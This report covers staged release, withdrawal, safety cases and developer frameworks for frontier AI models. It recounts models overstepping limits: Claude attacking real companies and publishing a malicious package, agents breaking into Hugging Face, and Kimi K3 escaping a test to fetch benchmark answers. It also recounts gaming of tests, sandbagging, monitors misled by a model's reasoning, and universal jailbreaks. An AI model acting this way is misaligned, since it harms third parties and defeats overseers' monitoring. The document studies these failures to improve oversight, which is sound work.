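OpenAI's disclosure of a break-in prompted Anthropic to look for break-ins by Claude. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. In these cases, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation and had connected it to the internet by mistake.

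In one case, Claude attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, it published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations Claude had broken into, and neither had noticed the break-in.

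In August, while assembling transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic found runs that its first search had missed. One contained a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as severe.

Anthropic had already had the evidence in its own files. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but mostly it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, so a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of those runs. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to the company that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.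 Given the dates, that is a fair criticism of Anthropic's monitoring at the time.

Anthropic has since run its newer monitors on the old transcripts. Those that block actions before they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Some that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the booby-trapped package, the case Anthropic finds most worrying. Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and these monitors treated the claim as true.

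The company's staff had made a similar mistake. In July they called the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, largely because of what Claude said it believed. They later reran the model from points in the transcript with stronger evidence that the systems were real, and it usually kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable. They now think its reasoning was biased toward continuing. When they showed fresh copies of the same model the individual results without the preceding reasoning, those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. This suggests that at least one monitor should judge what a model does without reading its explanations.

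Regular searches have also found smaller problems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. The company says the practical effects were minimal.

Customers used a better protected product than the one in these tests. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the hacking test. Monitoring customer use would therefore have given little warning of what the same models might do inside the company.

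### Harms that take months

Dependence on a chatbot may develop over half a year, too slowly for any of these methods to catch it in a short stage. People also change how they use a model while the developer monitors it. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that it had not focused on the use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier.

A 30-day stage can reveal early signs of harm, such as users who talk to the model for more hours each week or tell it that they have nobody else to talk to. These signs are ambiguous, because someone who spends six hours a day with a chatbot may be withdrawing from friends or may be working on a long project such as a dissertation.

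A better method is to keep one random group of people on the old version, give another the new one, and survey both for months. Suppose that 10% of people using the old version grow lonelier over a year, compared with 11% of those using the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 15,000 people in each group. ChatGPT has more than enough users, but its versions change too quickly. GPT-4o went through five major updates in its first year, so people who started on the new version would soon have been using something else. It might work better to vary one lasting feature between the groups, such as whether the model remembers earlier conversations.

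A short stage can reveal a large effect that appears quickly. But if dependence on the model takes three months to develop, a 30-day stage will miss it, even with a million users. Staging can still help if the developer keeps surveying the first users after releasing the model to everyone else. If the first users started three months earlier, a harm that takes six months to appear should show up in them three months before it shows up in the rest.

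## Withdrawing a model, and releases that cannot be undone

A developer that notices harm has to decide how much of the release to undo. How reversible a release is depends on how quickly the developer can cut off access, how much harm persists afterwards, and who suffers from the withdrawal itself.

Withdrawing a model quickly does not always undo the harm it has done, and can cause further harm. Microsoft took Tay offline after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that wrote scientific text, after three days because it made things up. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) points out that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. If a hosted model explained how to grow a dangerous virus, the company could cut off access just as quickly, but whoever had asked would still have the explanation. And if ambulance services had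 come to rely on the model, switching it off might lead to deaths.

### The available responses

*Deployment Corrections* takes the methods security teams use to handle computer break-ins and adapts them to AI models that turn out to be dangerous after release. It describes restrictions on users, how often they can use the model, its features and what they may use it for, with shutdown as the last resort. The table orders these roughly from mildest to strongest and lists rollback separately.

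| Response | When it helps | Main weakness | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter filters | The harm is visible in requests or answers | Attackers rephrase their requests | People with similar but legitimate requests |
| Lower usage limits | The harm depends on volume or speed | A single dangerous answer still gets through | Heavy users |
| Removal of a feature or permitted use | The harm depends on, say, web browsing or long unsupervised tasks | The same fault may appear elsewhere | Customers who built on that feature |
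| Suspension of some users | A few accounts cause the harm | They may return under other names | Anyone the developer suspends by mistake |
| Rollback | A recent update caused the harm | The earlier version may share the fault | People who need the newer abilities |
| Full shutdown | Nothing milder works, or nobody knows the cause | It cannot undo harm already done | Everyone who uses the model |

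The order is only rough, because suspending one customer is milder than removing a feature for everyone. Suspension is harder when people reach the model through another company's app, since the developer may not know who they are.

O'Brien and colleagues imagine a case in which a developer raises the number of requests customers can make each hour. The old limit, which looked like a matter of pricing, had held back a dangerous ability by making AI agents stall a few minutes into every hour. Under the new limit the agents can work without a break, and people use them to destabilise a small country's government and steal chip designs. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, and lifts it again months later, after identifying the attackers.

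In another of their scenarios, the weights of one company's model leak, and people use it to write attacks on a second company's filters. The second company can't patch the holes fast enough. It considers restricting the service to approved customers, but fears that attackers will hack into those accounts, so it shuts the model down completely. One company's irreversible release can therefore force another to withdraw its model.

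Developers usually have to choose a response before they know whether an alarm is real. Suppose the alarm has a probability *p* of being real, the harm would cost *h* per day if it is, and the response costs *c* per day. If the response would stop all the harm, it is worth using during the investigation when *p* × *h* is greater than *c*, or when *p* is greater than *c*/*h*. For a fault that would do $10 million of damage a day, a shutdown that costs customers $1 million a day is worthwhile if the probability is above 10%. A rollback that costs them $50,000 a day is worthwhile if it is above 0.5%. A developer with a good fallback can therefore act on much weaker evidence.

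### What has to be ready beforehand

A rollback requires a working earlier version that doesn't have the same fault, and keeping one available takes computing capacity. O'Brien and colleagues allow for withdrawing several versions at once when a developer can't tell whether the previous one is any safer. For customers whose work is critical to safety, they suggest agreeing in advance on a substitute, which could be an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. They add that in some areas, such as decisions about launching nuclear weapons, it may be better to limit the model's role than to rely on a fallback.

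The developer also needs written triggers for restricting or withdrawing a model. One example is evidence that somebody has used the model to design a new and dangerous pathogen. Staff would then call an emergency meeting, restrict the current model to safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous generation until they had fixed the problem. Staff also need general rules for strange behaviour that no trigger covers, including what to restrict while they investigate. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that triggers need continuous logging and monitoring. Otherwise, nobody will know when a trigger has been met.

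Somebody must have the authority to act at any hour, with a deputy in case they can't be reached. Toyota let any worker on its production line pull a cord to pause production. AI companies could similarly give many people the power to pause a model and far fewer the power to restart it. Drug trials already work somewhat like this. During the Covid-19 pandemic, AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly paused trials after participants fell ill, and AstraZeneca needed the approval of regulators in several countries to continue one of its trials. Because easy pauses can lead to false alarms, the first response should be mild. But the risk of false alarms is a weak reason to require executives to meet before anyone can act.

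Some responses to a problem have to be automatic, because the developer cannot take back a dangerous answer once it has reached a user. For slower decisions, customers need to know whom the developer will contact and how. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts permit emergency restrictions and require backup plans for safety-critical uses. They also recommend that staff train for events that are likely or would be severe. A full rehearsal, in which the developer actually moves some traffic to the older version, might also reveal technical problems, such as a customer's software no longer working with that version.

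### The removal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it stopped letting ChatGPT users choose its older models, including GPT-4o. That spring, it had rolled back an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, but this time it withdrew the whole model because it had a newer one to offer.

Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose writer credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that complaints quickly filled a question-and-answer session that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, held on Reddit.

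By Sunday, three days after the launch, Altman had said that GPT-4o would return. He admitted that OpenAI "for sure underestimated" how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reported that he announced the restoration on Tuesday and raised usage limits for GPT-5's reasoning model. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal, and that OpenAI planned to make GPT-5 feel warmer. GPT-4.5 stayed limited to subscribers on the more expensive Pro plan because it used so much computing power.

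Upvotes and cancelled subscriptions were enough to make OpenAI reverse its decision within five days, though they don't measure how many people suffered or how badly. If the company had removed GPT-4o because the model was harming some users, it would probably have faced much the same protest. Some of the loudest objections might have come from the people at greatest risk, since those who depend most on a model lose the most when it is withdrawn.

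Before a planned retirement, a developer can give users months of notice and let them use both the old model and its replacement for a while. In an emergency there isn't time for this, but the developer should at least offer a replacement and contact the users who will be most affected. More people come to depend on a model as they build it into their work and lives, so withdrawing it causes the least disruption in the early stages of release.

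### Copies that nobody can recall

O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their framework because the restrictions they propose are "largely unenforceable" on such models. If a fault appears, the developer can stop distributing the files and publish a repaired version, but anyone who has the old version can keep using it. This is an advantage for users who depend on a model. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, for example, those users could have kept running the model after the company withdrew it.

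The size of the largest models slows their spread a little. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, so most people would have to rent access from a company with suitable computers. Those companies could cut off most casual users by no longer offering a dangerous version, but governments and well-funded criminals could still run their own copies.

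A developer can offer the weights only to approved researchers first, but this is a weak form of vetted access. Solaiman notes that researchers share things within their own circles, and that the developer can't fully monitor whether they pass on passwords or the weights. She still considers the restriction useful because it makes access somewhat harder.

Stability AI's hosted stage for Stable Diffusion in 2022 ended after 12 days, when the model's weights leaked. Moonshot's hosted stage for K3.1 Pro was also planned to last 12 days. At 100,000 conversations a day, that would be enough to reveal a fault that occurs once in 400,000 conversations, if somebody notices every occurrence. A longer stage could reveal rarer faults, but it would also give thieves more time to steal the weights, so a developer that wants one has to protect the weights as carefully as if it never meant to publish them.

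### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. In between, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the model's hacking ability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before the deadline.

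In 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, whereas the strongest models did so in 20 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed all 32 in one of its ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the browser tasks or the network attack. The two institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

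Moonshot then published the weights (TechInformed, *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*). A reasonable judge might have approved this, given how far K3 was behind the leading models. In August, after the planned publication date, K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A short hosted stage can easily end before anyone discovers this sort of behaviour.

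For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to make the model itself less dangerous. The model's hacking skill had risen steadily during later training, which Moonshot traced to security material in the training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept general programming tasks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company measured the effect. The model received a program's source code, a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and the finished program, and had three attempts to take control of the program.

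| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

With the security material, the additional training raised the score by 57.2 percentage points. Removing the material reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Either the filtering missed a lot, or most of the skill came from learning to program, which is also how Anthropic explained the hacking ability of Mythos Preview. Removing material from training does have one advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because attackers must teach the model the missing ability instead of just stripping out refusals to recover an ability it already has. But they may not need to teach it more, since 81% of the tasks are already within reach.

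Moonshot made K3.1 Pro available through its apps and to software developers on 23 October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the company had published them. Moonshot announced that deadline the day it opened the hosted version, so the hosted period was closer to a preview than a deployment stage. Removing the training data was a more serious precaution.

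### Whether being behind the frontier is enough

Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It argued that K3.1 Pro was weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. An outside comparison of general ability, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), similarly put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December. The gap may be larger in hacking. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, based its estimate on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

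A weaker model may add danger even when stronger ones are already available, because the stronger ones come with safeguards. In their tests of K3, the British and American institutes had to switch off the American models' safeguards to measure what those models could do. A criminal using the public versions can't do that, and may get more help from a weaker model that never refuses. It would be fairer to compare the open-weight model without any safeguards with the closed models as the public can use them.

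The six-month lag is still useful if defenders use the stronger models to repair their software in the meantime, but it helps much less if most of the flaws remain when it ends. Maintainers had fixed only about 4% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic found in its own scans and reported to them.

### The case for publishing weights

The best argument for accepting these risks is that users of a closed model depend on one company's judgement. Researchers can repeat one another's tests on exactly the same version of an open-weight model, whereas a hosted model can change or become unavailable.

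Independence also matters to people whom a large company has little reason to serve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with hardly any commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone. Both examples are good arguments for small or specialised models, but much weaker arguments for publishing a model that can break into company networks.

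The argument that open weights help defenders does apply to powerful models. Moonshot contends that they let more organisations inspect their software, including old systems that get little attention, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an American model's guardrails hindered the defenders. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* noted that open-weight models helped fend off the attack. Closed developers could meet part of this need by approving defenders in advance, but an organisation that has never applied may not have time to do so during an attack.

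### What staging can still mean

Developers of open-weight models can stage everything that comes before they publish the weights. They can host the model first without promising a publication date, and set a condition that could prevent publication. Once the weights are public, people will be able to remove the model's refusals and train it further, so outside testers should do both before the developer decides whether to publish. For example, they could retrain the model on the hacking material that the developer left out of its training data. The testers would need access to the weights as well as the hosted product, perhaps on the developer's own computers to reduce the risk of a leak.

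To limit what becomes permanent, a developer can also publish a smaller model and keep the larger one hosted, or wait until defenders have repaired the flaws that a model as capable as the one being released can find. A model that passes every test can still become more dangerous later, when people find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools. If the model is hosted, the developer can respond by lowering a limit or removing a feature. Developers of open-weight models have to allow for such improvements in advance, by publishing only if the model would still be acceptable when noticeably more capable than it was in the tests.

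## What it takes to show that a model is ready

A developer that wants to move a model to its next stage has to argue from test results to a decision. It can make three different claims about danger, and readers of system cards easily mistake one for another:

- Testers found no danger.
- The model lacks a particular dangerous ability.
- The model is safe enough in this deployment.

That testers found no danger is mostly a fact about the tests, and it is true of any model that nobody has tested.

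A developer who claims that a model lacks an ability has to show that a determined person could not have got the model to use it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore calls for tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, at its highest settings and with the best tools available. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents' measured ability changes when testers raise the cap on computing power. Test length matters too. GPT-6 Astra took 29 hours to produce its first working attack on a web browser, so it would have failed a one-day test.

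A claim that a model is safe enough covers the model, its filters, its users and the staff who respond to problems. A model with very dangerous abilities can still be safe enough in this sense, as OpenAI claimed Astra was. Passing every test for such abilities doesn't show that a model is safe enough, because it can cause harm unrelated to weapons or hacking, as GPT-4o's flattering update did.

### Safety cases

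A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, the claim might be that a lift is safe for eight people. The evidence is that its cable held ten tonnes in a test, and the argument is that the lift and eight people together weigh far less than that. The case also rests on the assumption that the cable hasn't rusted since the test.

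In Britain, a company that runs a nuclear reactor has to write a safety case and keep it up to date. In it, the company goes through the faults that could occur, such as a burst cooling pipe, and explains how the reactor would shut down and stay cool in each. If the regulator isn't convinced, it can refuse to let the reactor start.

Aircraft makers have to show that any failure that would bring down an airliner is extremely improbable, which regulators take to mean about once in a billion flying hours. Under the 3/*p* rule, showing this through test flights alone would take three billion hours without such a failure. Engineers instead calculate how likely such a failure is from the measured failure rates of parts, and argue that the parts will not all fail for the same reason.

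AI developers can't calculate a model's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, because nobody knows the failure rate of a single weight. They have to rely on tests of the whole system and on arguments about what attackers will do.

A safety case can also be worthless. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk. The team that prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the exercise as paperwork. An AI developer that writes its safety case after announcing a launch date faces a similar temptation.

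### A small case, worked through

Suppose a developer wants to offer the public a chatbot that knows a lot of biology. The developer's main claim is that the chatbot will not significantly raise the chance that a person with basic technical training makes a known biological weapon. The chatbot is hypothetical, but the figures below come from OpenAI's tests of Astra.

The simplest argument would be that the chatbot can't help such a person. In 2024, AISI published a template for arguments of this type about hacking, but Astra's results rule out such an argument for biology. Astra beat the threshold based on experts' scores on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge, counting refusals as correct. On the fourth, a set of 108 questions about errors in published laboratory procedures, it scored 45% against a threshold of 54%. The developer should therefore assume that the chatbot could help,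 and base the case on its safeguards.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses dangerous requests | Safe responses to 99.8% of the most severe test requests | Attackers ask in ways that the test covers |
| A separate monitor blocks most of the dangerous answers that remain | Tests on difficult cases that experts have checked | A prompt that fools the model does not also fool the monitor |
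| Staff ban people who keep trying | Records of how soon bans follow the first flagged request | A novice needs many answers, and can't easily open new accounts |
| Vetted researchers, who have looser filters, do not misuse them | Identity checks and logs | Nobody takes over a researcher's account |
| Nobody steals the weights | Attacks by hired security experts | Real thieves are no better than the hired experts |

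OpenAI worries less about a single leaked answer, because it thinks a novice would probably need repeated help with many steps. Suppose the model answers 0.2% of severe requests and the monitor misses 5% of those answers. If the failures are independent, 0.002 × 0.05, or one severe request in 10,000, gets through. A novice who needs ten useful answers would need to make about 100,000 requests, and staff should notice long before that.

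But suppose the novice finds a universal jailbreak, a prompt that works for almost any forbidden request, and it defeats both the model's refusals and the monitor. Then ten requests are enough. The assumption that the model and the monitor fail independently is therefore the one most likely to be wrong. OpenAI tries to keep their failures independent by training the model's refusals separately from its classifiers. That helps with accidental failures, but attackers search for prompts that get past every safeguard. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

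The developer could replace the assumption with the more modest claim that finding a universal jailbreak takes a long time and that staff would discover and close it quickly. It could test this claim by recording how many hours skilled attackers need and how long each repair takes. Staff would then also know when to act, since a universal jailbreak that they can't close within the planned time would invalidate the case.

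This case covers only novices and known weapons. The developer would need a separate case for experts who want to design a new pathogen. OpenAI's tests suggest that an argument from inability may still work in that case, because Astra fell short of the threshold in all four.

### OpenAI's rules for release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a procedure for turning evidence like this into a decision. It concerns severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks models' abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and improving AI itself, any of which could lead to such harm. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat.

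OpenAI first runs automated tests. Each has a score, set in advance, that suggests a model may have reached a given capability level. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report, and the Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has reached that level, or asks for deeper study. If the model has reached it, staff write a Safeguards Report, which is close to a safety case. It lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work and what risk remains. A committee of the board oversees leadership's final decision.

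The framework requires safeguards before deployment at High and during development at Critical. It also has a stricter rule for each of the three abilities. OpenAI should "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

One clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

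The reasoning behind the clause is sound up to a point, because extra filters on OpenAI's model prevent little harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The release of a powerful open-weight model would be an obvious trigger. But OpenAI itself judges whether loosening its safeguards would raise the overall risk. And if every company adopted such a clause, one careless release could lead companies across the industry to loosen their safeguards, though each would still be supposed to keep them stronger than the careless company's.

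### What "Critical" required of GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI published this version of the framework in April 2025, it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 7 August 2026, before finishing that update, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as future work, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began to release Astra two days later.

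In the meantime, OpenAI held back a large reinforcement learning run until 28 August, though smaller training runs continued. It also paused Astra workloads that did not meet its new security rules, encrypted saved copies of the model, and had automated monitors check all use in which Astra could operate tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring took about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covered.

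Whether this complied with the rule to halt development depends on how one reads the rule. OpenAI could argue that it had worked out the necessary controls by the time it confirmed the rating, so it no longer had anything to halt. On a stricter reading, the company should have written the standard first, but it kept training Astra while still working the standard out. The stricter reading seems closer to the rule's purpose, since a developer that waits for certainty will do most of the training before the rule applies.

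The rating was cautious. A model is Critical for hacking if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. Besides attacking the browser, Astra took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, but those are only two targets, and the first criterion requires many. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing firm Irregular, reports that Astra solved 39% of the firm's hard challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A company looking for a way around its own rule could have used these results to rate Astra High.

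More support came in December from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) gives the times and costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
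| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a real company might be harder to break into. AISI still considers the results consistent with a Critical rating for both models.

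AISI switched off the safeguards against hacking for this test, so the results are strong evidence of what the models can do. They don't show whether OpenAI was right to release the models, because that decision depended on the safeguards. The public saw the results three months after Astra's release.

GPT-6.2 Astra takes about 36% as long as Astra to do the job and costs 39% as much, but both are rated Critical, the framework's highest level. Further gains in hacking ability won't change the rating, so future decisions will depend almost entirely on the Safeguards Report. OpenAI publishes only a summary of that report because the full version could help attackers.

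### Anthropic's move to risk reports

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were more rigid. Anthropic had to decide whether each model needed the protections of a particular "AI Safety Level". If staff could not "rule out" a dangerous ability through testing, the model needed the stronger protections.

The third version, which Anthropic adopted in February 2026, keeps the capability thresholds but puts more weight on an overall judgement. The company regularly publishes a Risk Report on all its models and their safeguards together. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must explain how that model changes the analysis. An executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision.

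An overall judgement suits the question better, because a model just below a threshold is hardly safer than one just above it. It also allows for interactions between models and safeguards that separate tests would miss. But it is harder for outsiders to say when Anthropic has broken the rule. They could previously point to a missing protection, but now they would have to show that the company weighed the evidence unreasonably.

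Fixed thresholds also leave more room for interpretation than they seem to. One Anthropic threshold covers models that "significantly help" moderately resourced teams of experts make new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic concedes that, on a very literal reading, Claude Mythos Preview and many other models already do this, because they make such people more productive in general. It interprets the threshold as help comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, concludes that Mythos Preview does not meet it, and plans to revise the wording. The interpretation is sensible, but Anthropic stated it when it already had a model that met the threshold as literally worded.

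### What the Mythos Preview system card admits

Mythos Preview was the first model to go through the new process. In its system card, Anthropic concludes that catastrophic risks remained low, but is unusually open about how weak some of the evidence for this was.

The model did so well on many of the tests with clear, objective scores that they could no longer measure its limits. Such a result can still justify assuming that a model is dangerous, but it can't show that the model lacks an ability. Anthropic was left with noisy trends in past performance and subjective reports from its own staff.

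Anthropic used both when it assessed whether Mythos Preview could speed up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one. The model had improved faster than the earlier trend, which Anthropic attributed to causes other than AI doing the research. It concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

Anthropic also discovered mistakes late in the process that could have led it to underestimate what the model could do and to overtrust monitors that read the model's written reasoning. Both errors would have made the model look safer than it was. The company says it isn't confident that it has found all such problems.

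Anthropic ran expert attacks and trials with human participants on an earlier version of the model because these take longer than automated tests. To apply the results to the later version, it used automated tests to argue that the two versions had similar dangerous abilities. This argument is weak where both versions get nearly full marks on the automated tests, because their abilities could still differ.

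The human trials remain the best evidence in the biology section. Anthropic asked people with doctorates in biology to plan a catastrophe with the model's help, and every plan had critical flaws. Experts could consistently produce largely feasible plans. Such trials are slow and expensive, but they can't saturate until people using the model do as well as the experts.

Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model had reached the threshold for known weapons, so it applied strong filters. A developer that assumes its model has reached the threshold no longer needs a precise test of ability, but it does need good evidence that the filters work.

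### Who sets the pass mark

A developer that chooses both the test and the score that counts as dangerous can ensure its model passes. OpenAI introduced three new tests of biological design with Astra's system card. In one, the model must predict how mutations change the behaviour of a human protein. OpenAI set the threshold for danger at 0.60 out of 1, and Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI says setting this threshold was difficult, and that it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

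But somebody has to choose a number, and publishing it at least lets other biologists dispute it. Some thresholds are also much less arbitrary than this one. For its virology test, OpenAI used 31%, roughly the score that the best fifth of the human experts reached. The company had begun replacing its old tests before it started testing Astra, and it reported Astra's results on the old tests one last time.

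It also had good reason to drop them. In one test, the model had to pick out proteins that would bind to a target without knowing how many there were. Some versions of the model saw "single_true" in the name of a variable in the test software and worked out that there was only one. Replacing a faulty test was better than keeping it to avoid suspicion.

These replies work well for thresholds based on human performance, but less well for a figure such as 0.60, which nobody can connect to a known amount of danger. A developer could make such figures more credible by agreeing on them in writing with outside experts before anyone runs the new model on the test.

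### Models that behave differently when tested

A model might recognise a test and hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in tests, the model could do so without its monitors detecting it. These findings come mainly from experiments in which testers pushed the model to evade them, so they don't establish that Astra sandbags without being pushed.

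A model can sandbag by failing a test on purpose, but it can't produce a working attack without the ability to build one. This is another reason to treat low scores as weaker evidence than high ones, provided the testers check for cheating. AISI found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. The Preparedness Framework requires testers either to find a method that overcomes sandbagging or to use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. Testers can make a simple estimate of this kind by counting refusals as correct answers.

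A model that behaves well only in tests is harder to allow for. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard task would attack the surrounding computer systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But on 28 September, less than four weeks after Astra's release, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models.

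Both results can be right, because the tests gave the model different opportunities to misbehave. But anyone who had seen only OpenAI's test would have expected Astra to do better in AISI's too. A developer can't solve this by assuming the worst, as it can with dangerous abilities, because it could never release a model it assumed would always misbehave. It can add safeguards that don't rely on the model behaving well, such as external controls that block unauthorised actions. It can also ask people who had no part in the training to design some of the tests, and wait for those results before release.

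## What makes an organisation reliable

Suppose two developers each release a model, and after a year neither model has done serious harm. One developer tested its model carefully and would have stopped the release if it had found a fault it couldn't fix. The other skipped most of the tests and was lucky. Each now has a much stronger model, and an outsider has to decide which developer to trust. The outsider can't decide by comparing the old models, because they were equally safe.

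Even several clean releases are fairly weak evidence that a developer is careful. Suppose a careful developer lets a serious fault through in 2% of its releases and a careless one in 20%. If an outsider thinks a developer is equally likely to be either, they should expect an 11% chance of a serious fault in its next release. One clean release raises the probability that the developer is careful from 50% to about 55% and lowers the chance of a fault in the next release to about 10%. Ten clean releases would raise the probability that it is careful to 88%, but by then the company may have replaced its models and much of its staff.

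An outsider can learn more from how a developer works. If 30% of careful developers have stopped a release over a safety problem, compared with 3% of careless ones, learning of one such stop raises the probability that a developer is careful from 50% to 91%. Researchers have spent about forty years looking for habits that distinguish careful organisations from careless ones, mostly in organisations whose mistakes can kill people.

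### Five habits of reliable organisations

A high-reliability organisation does complicated, dangerous work for long periods with very few serious accidents. The idea came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who studied air traffic control, power plants and warships in the 1980s. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on aircraft carriers as the most extreme work the group had seen. Crews launch and land jets on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons, yet serious accidents are rare.

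Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study how organisations behave, set out five principles of reliable organisations in *Managing the Unexpected* (2007). The first three are about noticing trouble early and the last two about containing it. The examples here come from aircraft carriers and air traffic control.

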